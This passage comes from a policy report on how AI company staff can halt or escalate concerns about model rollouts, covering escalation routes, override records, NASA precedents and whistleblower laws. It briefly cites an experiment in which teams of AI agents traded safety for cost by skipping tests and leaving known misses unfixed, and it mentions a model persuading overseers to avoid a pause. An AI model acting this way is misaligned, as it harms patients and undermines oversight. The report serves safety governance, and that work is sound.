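This evidence comes from one company and a small number of crews, but the explanation is convincing. People may find it easier to stop when there is another way to finish the work. An AI company could let a tester choose "keep the rollout at 5 per cent" or "send medical questions to the old version" as well as "stop the release". The first two options would let her propose a different way to launch, which is easier than telling a colleague that his launch is unsafe.

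Havinga and colleagues are also sceptical of assertiveness training. Such training has made junior aircrew more willing to challenge their superiors in exercises, but research has not found that the wider programmes it belongs to make flying safer. They add that a stop-work policy often creates a duty to stop, which managers can use to blame workers after an accident. An employee who pledges to halt any dangerous release may gain more liability than power. Protection from retaliation also matters, and it depends partly on the law.

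### A safety lead in teams of AI agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on whether everyone or one named member should be responsible for safety, but its teams were made up of AI agents. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude models build software for deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They couldn't do both, so the researchers could see which goal the agents sacrificed.

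A single agent usually caught more cases than a team of one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the gap was about 59 percentage points. Agents in a team were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw that it was missing patients.

The researchers then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Neither telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety nor requiring programmers to take concerns to the manager closed the gap. Making one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an average of about 26 percentage points across five models, with effects ranging from none for Claude Opus 4.1 to about 79 points for Mythos Preview. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the lead improved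 the safety score by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. Combining the lead with a written safety specification was the most reliable remedy in both tasks.

This experiment shows very little about people. Workers say they don't stop mainly because of their jobs, their shares and their colleagues, and the agents had none of these. The experiment also didn't test the authority to halt, because the safety lead could repair the program but not stop a release. The result is more useful to a company that uses teams of agents for its own testing, since asking all of them to look out for safety may mean that none of them runs the final check. For human staff, it is at most a reason to try the same comparison with people.

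### Proposals for AI companies

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a government AI project, any member of the technical staff can order a halt to a training run. A senior person in a rotating post carries out the order, and no one else has to approve it. While on duty, that person stays away from the model, in case it has become persuasive enough to talk its overseers out of a pause. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board decides whether training resumes.

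The plan separates the authority to start a halt from the authority to end one, much as the offshore rule does. But Hastings-Woodhouse designed it for a project with no domestic competitors and a board that has legal power over the project. A company could adopt the rotating contact right away. But its board may meet only four times a year, so for an ordinary product the company would need someone else who could decide within a day whether to resume.

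If staff are to have the authority to halt the rollout, the contact also has to follow their instruction when she thinks it is foolish. If she may refuse, she is a duty officer with stop authority and the staff are only advising her. Either arrangement can work, but employees should know which one they have before they need it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues prefer the example of a rocket launch, where a controller asks each station whether it is ready and a single "no-go" holds the countdown, without anyone at the station having to win an argument first. The poll gives a veto to perhaps a dozen specialists, each responsible for different equipment, so their judgements overlap less than those of 200 people reading one dashboard. Everyone polled must also answer, and someone who would never interrupt a launch may still say no when asked directly. For the assistant, the release manager could ask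 the clinical, security and support leads for a "go" before each expansion and treat a missing answer as a "no".

They also propose a test for any organisation that says someone inside it can stop a system. It should be able to name that person, give the date the arrangement took effect and a number that outsiders can check, and point to a stop that someone has used or that it has tested under independent observation. If nobody has ever used or tested the stop, it should say so. The test is sensible, even though three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions and so have an interest in companies keeping such records.

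The invented company could rehearse a halt by sending a test warning through the ordinary channel shortly before a practice release was due to expand, without telling the duty officer in advance. It would record how long the warning took to reach her, whether she ordered a hold, and whether the release stayed where it was. It would repeat the drill a few times, sometimes at weekends and sometimes with the head of product arguing against her, to see whether she can use her authority when someone senior objects.

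## Escalation routes and recorded overrides

A drill can show that a warning reaches the duty officer. It won't show what happens if she reads the warning and does nothing, or if she rejects it and the tester still thinks people will get hurt. An escalation route, the path by which a warning reaches people with the power and the duty to act on it, has to cover both cases. It has five parts, and the invented company could settle all of them on one page:

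| Part | What the company might write | What may happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The duty officer, or her deputy if she hasn't acknowledged the message within an hour | The message sits in a channel that everyone reads and nobody owns |
| Deadline | An answer on the substance within four working hours | The team puts the warning on next week's agenda |
| State of the rollout | It stays at its current percentage until someone answers | The release reaches 25 per cent while people are still reading |
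| Appeal | The safety head, who did not approve the release | The tester has to go back to the person who turned her down |
| Record | The warning in the tester's own words, the answer, a name and a time | After an accident, nobody can establish who knew what |

The appeal needs a deadline too. If the duty officer rejects the warning on Tuesday evening, the safety head could have until noon on Wednesday to confirm or reverse that decision, so an appeal would delay the expansion by three hours. After that, the tester would need new evidence to reopen the matter.

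### When the deadline passes

The company has to decide beforehand whether the release will expand or stay at 5 per cent if nobody has answered by nine o'clock.

There is a reasonable case for letting the rollout expand while a tester's warning is unanswered. The people who approved the release looked at far more evidence than one tester has, and they may have ignored her message because they thought it was unimportant. If an unanswered warning is enough to stop a launch, anyone can delay one by sending a worrying message on a busy evening.

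If the launch can go ahead when nobody answers the warning, the launch team gets what it wants by not replying. The tester then has to chase an answer, and a tester who is a contractor may not know who to call. If the release instead stays at 5 per cent until someone answers, the launch team has to do the chasing. Its members know the managers and want the answer, so they will probably get one.

This effect on behaviour can matter more than the merits of any single warning. Suppose a company receives 100 serious warnings a year, five of them correct, and whoever answers a warning judges it correctly. As before, a hold costs $2 million and prevents $80 million of harm if the warning is correct.

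| If nobody answers | Warnings a year | Unanswered | Yearly cost of the unanswered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rollout continues | 100 | 40, of which 2 are correct | $160 million in harm |
| The rollout holds, and the launch team chases answers | 100 | 10 | $20 million in delay |
| The same, but staff send three times as many warnings | 300 | 30 | $60 million in delay |
| Staff send three times as many, and nobody answers faster | 300 | 120 | $240 million in delay |

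With 300 warnings, only one in 60 is correct, which is below the break-even chance of one in 40. An officer judging one such warning alone would be right to let the release expand. Holding is still the default with the lower expected loss as long as it gets most warnings answered. Otherwise, it has the highest expected loss of any arrangement in the table. These figures are invented, so a company should count how often its own deadlines pass without an answer and reconsider the default if holds pile up.

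If stopping a release would be dangerous, as with an urgent security fix, the default should be to continue while the warning goes automatically to the next person up. After general release, the company could switch off only the narrowest feature that the warning concerns, such as advice on medicines in long conversations.

### Bad news in software projects

An escalation route also has to work for people who dislike giving bad news and people who dislike hearing it. Software project researchers call the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect, and decision-makers' failure to heed it the deaf effect. Software projects are a fair comparison with AI rollouts because their real progress and quality are much harder to see than those of a house under construction, as *Psychologische valkuilen bij grote IT-projecten* (Nuijten and Commandeur, 2016) points out.

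*'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2004) reports that senior managers often need weeks, months or even years to become fully aware that a large project has gone wrong. People who report bad news often lose face and sometimes lose their jobs, as Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) note in *Reporting bad news on software projects*. In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001) describe an experiment that varied how much damage silence would cause and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. Their model explained a significant part of people's reluctance to report. Most warnings about an AI release involve no wrongdoing, so staff may not think to send them to a channel that the company advertises for misconduct.

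Each extra person in the chain makes a warning less likely to get through. If three managers each pass it on intact 80 per cent of the time, it reaches the executive intact only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). This is a good reason to let testers write to the duty officer directly.

The deaf effect starts after a warning has reached managers. Mark Keil and Daniel Robey described it after interviewing auditors who had warned about troubled projects. Managers had ignored the warnings, and an auditor could even lose his job for giving one, according to *Nudging with Descriptive Social Norms to Overcome the Deaf Effect*.

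Later researchers looked for the causes in experiments. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007), 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had received a report of serious problems and had to choose between putting the system into use and holding it for further testing. Cuellar varied how credible the reporter was and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the report was, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) likewise found that people ignore warnings from someone who lacks credibility or has no assigned role in giving them. In his dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (2009), Cuellar added that people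 are more likely to ignore a warning when they overestimate their control or think the organisation is highly politicised.

Sarens and Nuijten (2016) describe an early experiment in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* that lowered an auditor's credibility by describing him as someone who tended to cry wolf. Such a loss of credibility would be a problem at AI companies, because under the break-even rule an officer should sometimes hold a release when the warning comes from a tester who is usually wrong.

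Nuijten and Commandeur tested whether it matters how the decision-maker sees the messenger. In their first experiment, 200 students on information-management courses read about an IT project that should earn €60 million. An internal auditor had found large gaps in its testing. Some students read that the auditor had a history of working as a partner, and others that he had a history as an opponent. The auditor's warning also came in two versions with identical content:

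- In the version about gains, continuing offered a one-in-three chance of the €60 million and a two-in-three chance of nothing, while stopping would yield €20 million.
- In the version about losses, continuing offered a one-in-three chance of meeting the plan and a two-in-three chance of falling €60 million short, while stopping meant falling €40 million short.

Students were less willing to continue when the warning came from a partner (a regression coefficient of −0.38) and when it described gains (−0.33). When the warning described losses, who sent it made little difference. The second experiment, with 134 executive master's students, varied how much control participants felt they had, for example by placing the project's experts close by or far away. People who felt more in control were more willing to continue (0.36) and reacted more strongly to whether the auditor was a partner or an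 opponent. The English-language account, *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016), reports that people warned by a partner considered the warning more relevant and the project riskier.

These results are good evidence that the messenger matters, but they don't show that the people who continued were making a mistake. In the first experiment, continuing offered a one-in-three chance of €60 million, which is worth €20 million on average, the same amount that stopping guaranteed. A launch team that ignores nine transcripts may be making a much worse choice.

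In the *Nudging* experiment, with 171 undergraduates, decision-makers were more likely to heed an auditor who mentioned that their peers usually follow such advice, especially if they saw the auditor as a partner. A duty officer could add to a warning, if true, that most teams at the company hold a release in this situation. Such a remark could backfire if it presents the wrong behaviour as common. Visitors to a national park in Arizona stole about 8 per cent more petrified wood after reading that many earlier visitors had taken some.

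Sarens and Nuijten studied 11 cases from real projects, as internal auditors remembered them. Managers had failed to hear the warning, ignored it or overruled it, and the researchers count all three as deafness. An AI company should count a reasoned overruling separately, as an override. The cases come only from the auditors, who chose which ones to describe.

A company can apply these findings by writing into a tester's contract that warning the duty officer is part of the job, which gives the tester the kind of assigned role that mattered in the experiments. The duty officer can also forward the warning under her own name. It helps if the launch team regards her as a partner, but someone who works closely with a team for months may become reluctant to tell it bad news. An escalation route should therefore specify a deadline and a default instead of relying on persuasion.

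### What AI developers publish

Anthropic first published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that it covers only those breaches and leaves other misconduct to policies the company had not made public. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns.

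Under the February 2026 text, staff can report under their own names or anonymously, but an informal approach to a colleague or manager doesn't count as a report. A message like the tester's, sent to the launch team, would therefore not start an investigation even if it concerned a breach of the policy. The distinction is reasonable because researchers discuss doubts all day and nobody could investigate every conversation. But people often raise their first suspicions informally, and an employee may believe she has reported something when she hasn't. Managers could avoid this by asking anyone who brings them a serious worry whether she wants to report it formally.

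The Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves deployments, also receives these reports. Under version 3.4 of the scaling policy, Anthropic must also offer staff other recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board. In December 2025, such reports went to the company's president. The new rule is better, although that board member need not be independent of management. It is also unclear whether a report that a release breaches the policy "concerns the conduct" of the officer who approved it. An employee making such a report would be wise to choose a recipient other than the officer.

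Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it substantiates and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not. If the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it promptly tells the board and may also tell the public. However, the published text sets no deadline for the investigation, so even a "prompt" notice to the board could come after the release. It also does not require the company to pause a release while it investigates.

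The policy also protects staff from punishment if they refuse work, such as shipping a model, that they reasonably believe would breach the scaling policy. This protection depends on the company keeping its word. An engineer's refusal might delay a release that only she knows how to ship, but in a large team someone else can usually ship it.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers a much wider range of concerns. It applies to any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products could harm customers, third parties or society, and gives weaknesses in "rollout safety protocols" as one example. The hypothetical tester's warning would clearly qualify. OpenAI encourages staff to raise concerns through ordinary discussion first, but they can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line at any time.

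Compliance then works with experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with sufficient information. This is a sensible question to ask about a deferred warning. If the head of product has never seen the nine transcripts, she can't have had sufficient information. But Compliance could also close a case because the right people had decided, without establishing whether the person who raised it was correct. Compliance can take the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation.

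AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the company for promising to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. But the policy lists those deadlines under misconduct. For safety concerns, OpenAI promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended. The company treats intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so the deadlines cover a report that a colleague deliberately skipped a test but not a report that the test was inadequate.

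| Part of the route | Anthropic, for breaches of its scaling policy | OpenAI, for AI safety concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another recipient whom the employee chooses | Compliance, after or instead of ordinary discussion |
| Deadline | "Promptly", with no number of days | None |
| State of the rollout | No pause specified | No pause specified |
| Going higher | Quarterly board updates, and prompt notice of serious substantiated reports | Leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee, if the reviewers think it appropriate |
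| Record | The report and the findings | Compliance tracks each concern |

AIWI also points out that OpenAI describes no way to appeal and no regular reports to the board about how staff use the system. Either company may do more than it has published, and staff have further legal channels, but neither published route would guarantee the tester an answer by nine o'clock.

Employees at other companies have even less guidance. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI said it had a private policy, and Google DeepMind pointed to a public code of conduct and internal policies. AIWI reported that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Contractors and prospective employees can't check whether a private policy is good.

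### NASA after Columbia

NASA had to rebuild its escalation routes after both effects contributed to the loss of a shuttle. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, and managers turned the requests down. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email objecting strongly and showed it to a colleague but never sent it to managers. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

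The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as engineers had before the Challenger launch. It also criticised the power that programme managers, who answered for cost and schedule, had over technical standards and exceptions to them. The board recommended that an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for cost or schedule, control the technical requirements and decide on every waiver.

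NASA set up a technical authority and later organised it into three branches, for engineering, safety and health. Its staff have their own chain of command up to NASA headquarters, so an engineer who objects to a programme manager's decision has a superior who doesn't work for that manager. An AI company could copy this by having its safety staff report to someone outside the product organisation who controls their pay and promotion.

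NASA's rules for space flight projects include a dissent procedure. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. If they file a dissent, the two sides jointly write up the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. This account goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is also told. Managers must document their decision and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

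The joint account requires each side to state the other's position in terms the other will sign, which makes it harder for a manager to soften a warning on its way up. Writing it takes time. For urgent disputes, NASA lets the two sides present their case orally and write it down afterwards. An AI company in the middle of a rollout would need the same option.

NASA prefers to settle a dispute between a project manager and the technical authority before anyone acts. But if the manager thinks it best for the project, she can proceed "at risk" while the dispute is escalated, as long as the next level of the technical authority knows. This rule is reasonable for a design decision that engineers can revisit next month, but it would be a bad one for a launch or for giving an AI agent access to customers' bank accounts.

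### A launch over two "no-go" votes

NASA was still working out these arrangements in June 2006, when it met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly mission STS-121. On the previous flight, a year earlier, a large piece of foam had come off the external fuel tank and narrowly missed the shuttle. Engineers had since removed the foam from that part of the tank but had not yet redesigned dozens of smaller foam wedges known as ice-frost ramps. Bryan O'Connor, NASA's chief of safety, and Christopher Scolese, its chief engineer, both went on record as "no-go" because of those ramps.

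Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, decided to launch anyway. He accepted that the ramps might shed dangerous foam but argued that this threatened the shuttle more than the crew. The astronauts could inspect the heat shield in orbit and, if they found serious damage, stay on the International Space Station until another shuttle could bring them home. Griffin also thought waiting would squeeze the remaining flights into fewer years and create more pressure later. O'Connor and Scolese said they could accept the decision because the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery launched on 4 July and landed safely on 17 July.

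This was an override. Griffin, who had the power to decide, received the warning before the launch, in the words of the people who gave it. He answered its substance and gave his reasons under his own name. The officials who approved the Challenger launch had never heard that engineers recommended against it. O'Connor and Scolese's independence guaranteed that Griffin heard them, but they had no veto.

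Griffin's reasons were open to challenge. The rescue shuttle would have needed a tank with the same kind of ramps, so the plan for saving the crew depended partly on the hardware in dispute. His argument about schedule is also uncomfortable, because schedule pressure had contributed to the loss of Columbia. But he was right that delay has its own risks, and his two critics agreed with him about the refuge. The decision seems defensible, but there was also a strong case for waiting for new ramps.

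The safe landing is only weak evidence that the launch was justified. Suppose the launch was justified if the chance of losing the shuttle was 1 in 100 and unjustified if it was 1 in 20, and that these two risks seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of a safe landing was 99 per cent in the first case and 95 per cent in the second, so a safe landing raises the probability that the launch was justified from 50 to only 51 per cent. Before 2003, shuttles had often returned safely after losing foam, and managers had come to treat those landings as evidence that foam was not a serious danger.

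The more overrides a company records, the more it can learn from their results. If a head of product overrides 40 warnings and gives each a 2 per cent chance of leading to serious harm, she should expect about one such harm. If her estimates were right, the chance of three or more would be less than 5 per cent. If three or more did occur, her superiors would have good reason to think that she underestimates risk, even if each decision looked sensible on its own.

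### What an override record should contain

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of every consequential decision to cover the evidence, the challenge, the decider, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. For the invented assistant, the head of product could record the following before the release expands:

- The tester's message in her own words, with the nine transcripts, the model version and the time it arrived.
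- The decision, the time, and the name of the person who made it.
- A reason that addresses the warning, such as a test showing that the old version gives the same advice equally often, with the results attached.
- Her estimate of the chance that the tester is right, and of how many people would suffer harm if so.
- How quickly the company can return users to the old version, and which effects it can't undo.
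- What would change the decision, such as one confirmed case of a user who stopped a prescribed medicine, and the date on which the override lapses.
- A line from the tester on whether the record describes her warning fairly.

A good override record takes perhaps half an hour to write. The hardest part is the reason for overriding the warning, because "users like the new version" would look inadequate beside a transcript in which the assistant talks someone out of taking blood thinners. Writing the reason down may change the decision, which is more useful than having someone to blame later. The lapse date prevents an override granted at 5 per cent of the rollout from still applying, unnoticed, at 100 per cent.

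Rosenbacke and colleagues would show the full record to an independent supervisor and publish only a summary. The summary would name anyone who overrode a warning, but only the supervisor would see the names of those who raised it, so that junior staff can object without being punished. This would protect them less in a small launch team, where everybody knows who tests the medical conversations. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the record to include earlier decisions that made a release hard to stop, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. Recording every small choice this way would make the important ones hard to find, so a company needs a threshold, and an unresolved warning of serious harm is a natural one.

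The main objection to recording overrides is that it makes people defensive. If a manager's name goes on every override, she may hold back harmless releases to protect herself. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare her to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. She may also discuss the decision off the record and write a bland version afterwards, or ask a lawyer to draft her reasons. Staff can be defensive too. Someone who expects the boss to overrule a "no-go" risks little by recording one, and the record will make them look good if something goes wrong.

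Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should judge the decision instead of its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the manager disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. That is the right standard, but people find it hard to ignore a death when they judge the decision that preceded it, and experiments on whether judging people this way improves their choices have had mixed results. A manager would be wise not to rely completely on this standard.

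A simpler remedy is to record holds in the same way. If only overrides carry a name, holding is always the safer choice for the manager. Recording a name, a reason and an estimate of how the delay will harm users for each hold would make her justify whichever she chooses. The company can then review both lists each quarter. A manager who never overrides a warning may be relying on the testers to avoid responsibility for the decision, while one who overrides every warning and gives the same two-sentence reason each time has probably stopped reading the warnings.

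## Legal protection for staff and stops held by outsiders

Suppose the head of product overrides the tester's warning, the safety head confirms the override at noon on Wednesday, and the assistant goes to 25 per cent of users. The tester still believes people will stop taking medicines they need, but the company has followed its own rules, and only someone outside it can now change the outcome.

The law could forbid a company to punish an employee who warns about a release, give her an authority to report to, or give that authority the power to halt the release. Legislators have done a good deal about punishment and reporting but much less about halting releases, so an employee may be able to report a dangerous release safely, but only to an official who can't stop it.

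### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, is the most important American law on warnings from AI developers' staff. It covers companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power, and it sets its strictest requirements for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text, including the whistleblower chapter, in *California SB 53* (2025).

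Under that chapter, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports certain dangers, or use a contract to prevent her from doing so. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic risk".

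The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

The tester's warning doesn't qualify, because bad advice about tablets isn't on that list and any deaths would happen to different people at different times. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the legal research organisation LawAI criticises the single-incident rule because a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events without meeting it. LawAI also worries that staff will stay silent because nobody can predict whether a new kind of risk would harm 49 people or 51.

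Reporting a breach of the law is easier. Any employee can do so under California's older labour code, and SB 53 added new legal duties for companies. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who sees her company skip a test it promised in its framework can therefore report the omission without showing that anyone would get hurt. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. These penalties give the published frameworks some legal force, but also give companies a reason to promise "a strong argument" instead of specific tests.

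Large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the person monthly on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report. This quarterly sharing fixes one weakness in the companies' own policies, because a manager can't keep every report from the board. But a monthly update is too slow for a rollout that expands the next day, and the company doesn't have to hold the release while it investigates.

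Anonymity may also be weak in practice. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if few people are allowed to use the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs "reasonable cause", a stricter standard, to claim protection from retaliation. If she reported an honest but poorly supported suspicion and her employer identified and punished her, she could have no claim under SB 53.

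The rules on evidence are the strongest part of the chapter. An employee who sues must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten other employees. The state's own fine for retaliation is trivial. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 per cent of the minimum revenue at which a company counts as large.

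Contractors have none of these protections, although many people who test models are contractors. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. Late amendments removed contractors and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature.

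### New York, the European Union and Congress

Other laws are broader in some respects, but none promises an answer within days.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Reply owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the law's safety rules | Monthly updates, through the internal channel |
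| California's general labour code | Employees | Breaches of any law | None specified |
| New York's general labour law | Employees and many contractors | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | None specified |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU laws | Acknowledgement within seven days and feedback within three months |
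| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal US bill | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of law, and failure to respond to serious dangers | None specified |

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred a company from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped that ban when they rewrote the law to resemble California's. With the ban in place, an employee who reported such a release would have been reporting a violation of the law. Dropping it therefore removed a possible way to stop a release and weakened the position of anyone who warned about one.

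New York protects staff mainly through its general labour law, which suits the tester better than SB 53 does. She could report a danger to public health without naming a law the company had broken, and could do so as a contractor. LawAI notes that New York's rules cover significant harm to even one person.

In the EU, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. A person can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. If she is then disadvantaged at work, the employer has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. Californian law has no equivalent protection, which could matter in San Francisco, where, as LawAI points out, both members of a couple often work in AI. The European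 AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when an authority has failed to act in time or when the danger to the public is imminent. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in an emergency. The directive's weakness is that it only covers reports about breaches of law. A tester with nine transcripts might struggle to say which article of the AI Act her employer has broken, although the directive also covers reports about product safety and consumer protection law. Even when a report is covered, an authority can take three months to respond, or six in justified cases.

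Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide, including those who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial danger to public safety, and so would fill the largest gap in SB 53. Like the state laws, it would protect the person who gives the warning but would not require anyone to act on it.

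### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation OpenAI had asked to audit it.

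The two sides disagree about the reasons. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct in how the three handled information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it acted after "a thorough investigation". Korbak said the company told him verbally that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had opened an executive's email, using access that the company had given her for recruiting and had not removed when she asked. In their joint letter, they say the dismissals have made current staff "afraid to speak".

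Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether this was retaliation, but the case exposes a gap in the law even if OpenAI's account is correct. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and certain people inside the company, so it probably doesn't cover telling something to an outside evaluator. LawAI notes that the law doesn't protect the evaluators from retaliation either. A developer that brings in outsiders to check its work can therefore still discipline an employee for telling them too much, and the employee may not know where the limit is. The company could remove much of this doubt with a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators. OpenAI's protocols for its new assessors, announced six weeks later, include a section on discussions with employees.

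Three people's experience also can't show how many of their colleagues trust the official channels. California's Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the whistleblower reports received, starting in January 2027. This should provide some evidence, but it won't count people who decided not to report. To estimate their number, a company or an outside body would have to ask staff anonymously whether they know where to send a warning, whether they have ever held one back, and why.

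### What an authority can do with a warning

LawAI finds that if California's Attorney General receives a credible warning that a model is about to escape its developer's control, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports from companies, has no clear power to make them change their behaviour. SB 53 requires companies to report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It doesn't require them to tell the office about a specific danger before an incident, which leaves employees to give that warning.

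The federal government has no dedicated power to halt an AI deployment either. A June 2026 executive order recognised the risks of frontier models, but Perez notes that it didn't say who may halt a deployment and expressly declined to authorise compulsory approval before release. The government relied on export controls when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models that month. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July, but by October Congress had passed no law on stopping AI systems.

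Perez examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None of the forty fully explains how the people who control different parts of a system should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. The American offshore rule on stop-work authority is clearer about when work may resume.

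A single binding rule that someone enforces could do more than thirty vague ones, but Perez's survey fits what happened in 2026, when the authorities and companies that stopped AI systems used powers or defences that nobody had designed for that purpose. He proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an AI agent at every point where someone could halt it, emergency authority to order a stop through infrastructure such as cloud services, and enforceable access to evidence for supervisors and independent evaluators.

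### Stop duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the most developed of these laws. Its best-known provision on stopping requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Other provisions say more about who has to act:

| Who | Duty or power | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Build it so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it safely | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
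| Provider of a high-risk system | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it on finding reason to think it breaks the rules | The same |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Suspend use on finding reason to think it may present a risk, and tell the provider and the authority | The same |
| European Commission | Ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | 2 August 2026 |

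The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them. They would now start in December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and in August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, which would usually include a medical device.

The deployer's duty to suspend use is the most helpful to staff who raise warnings. Suppose a hospital in the EU uses the tool that spots patients who are getting worse, and a nurse reports three missed patients of the same kind. If her report gives the hospital reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger patients' health, it must suspend use, even without proof that the tool is defective. Continuing despite such a report would be a breach that the nurse could take to the authority. The hospital must also give the people who oversee the tool the authority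 they need, so a manager can't satisfy the law by naming an overseer who has to ask permission.

These rules mostly don't cover the invented assistant. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because users ask it about tablets, so these provisions wouldn't require the developer to build the stop procedure or suspend anything. The Commission's power over general-purpose models comes closer to letting an outsider stop a rollout. The Commission can back a request with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is designed for problems with the model as a whole, though, and officials would normally gather evidence and talk to the company first. That could work for a model that has been on the market for months, but it would hardly be fast enough to stop an expansion at nine the next morning.

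### Anthropic's draft bill

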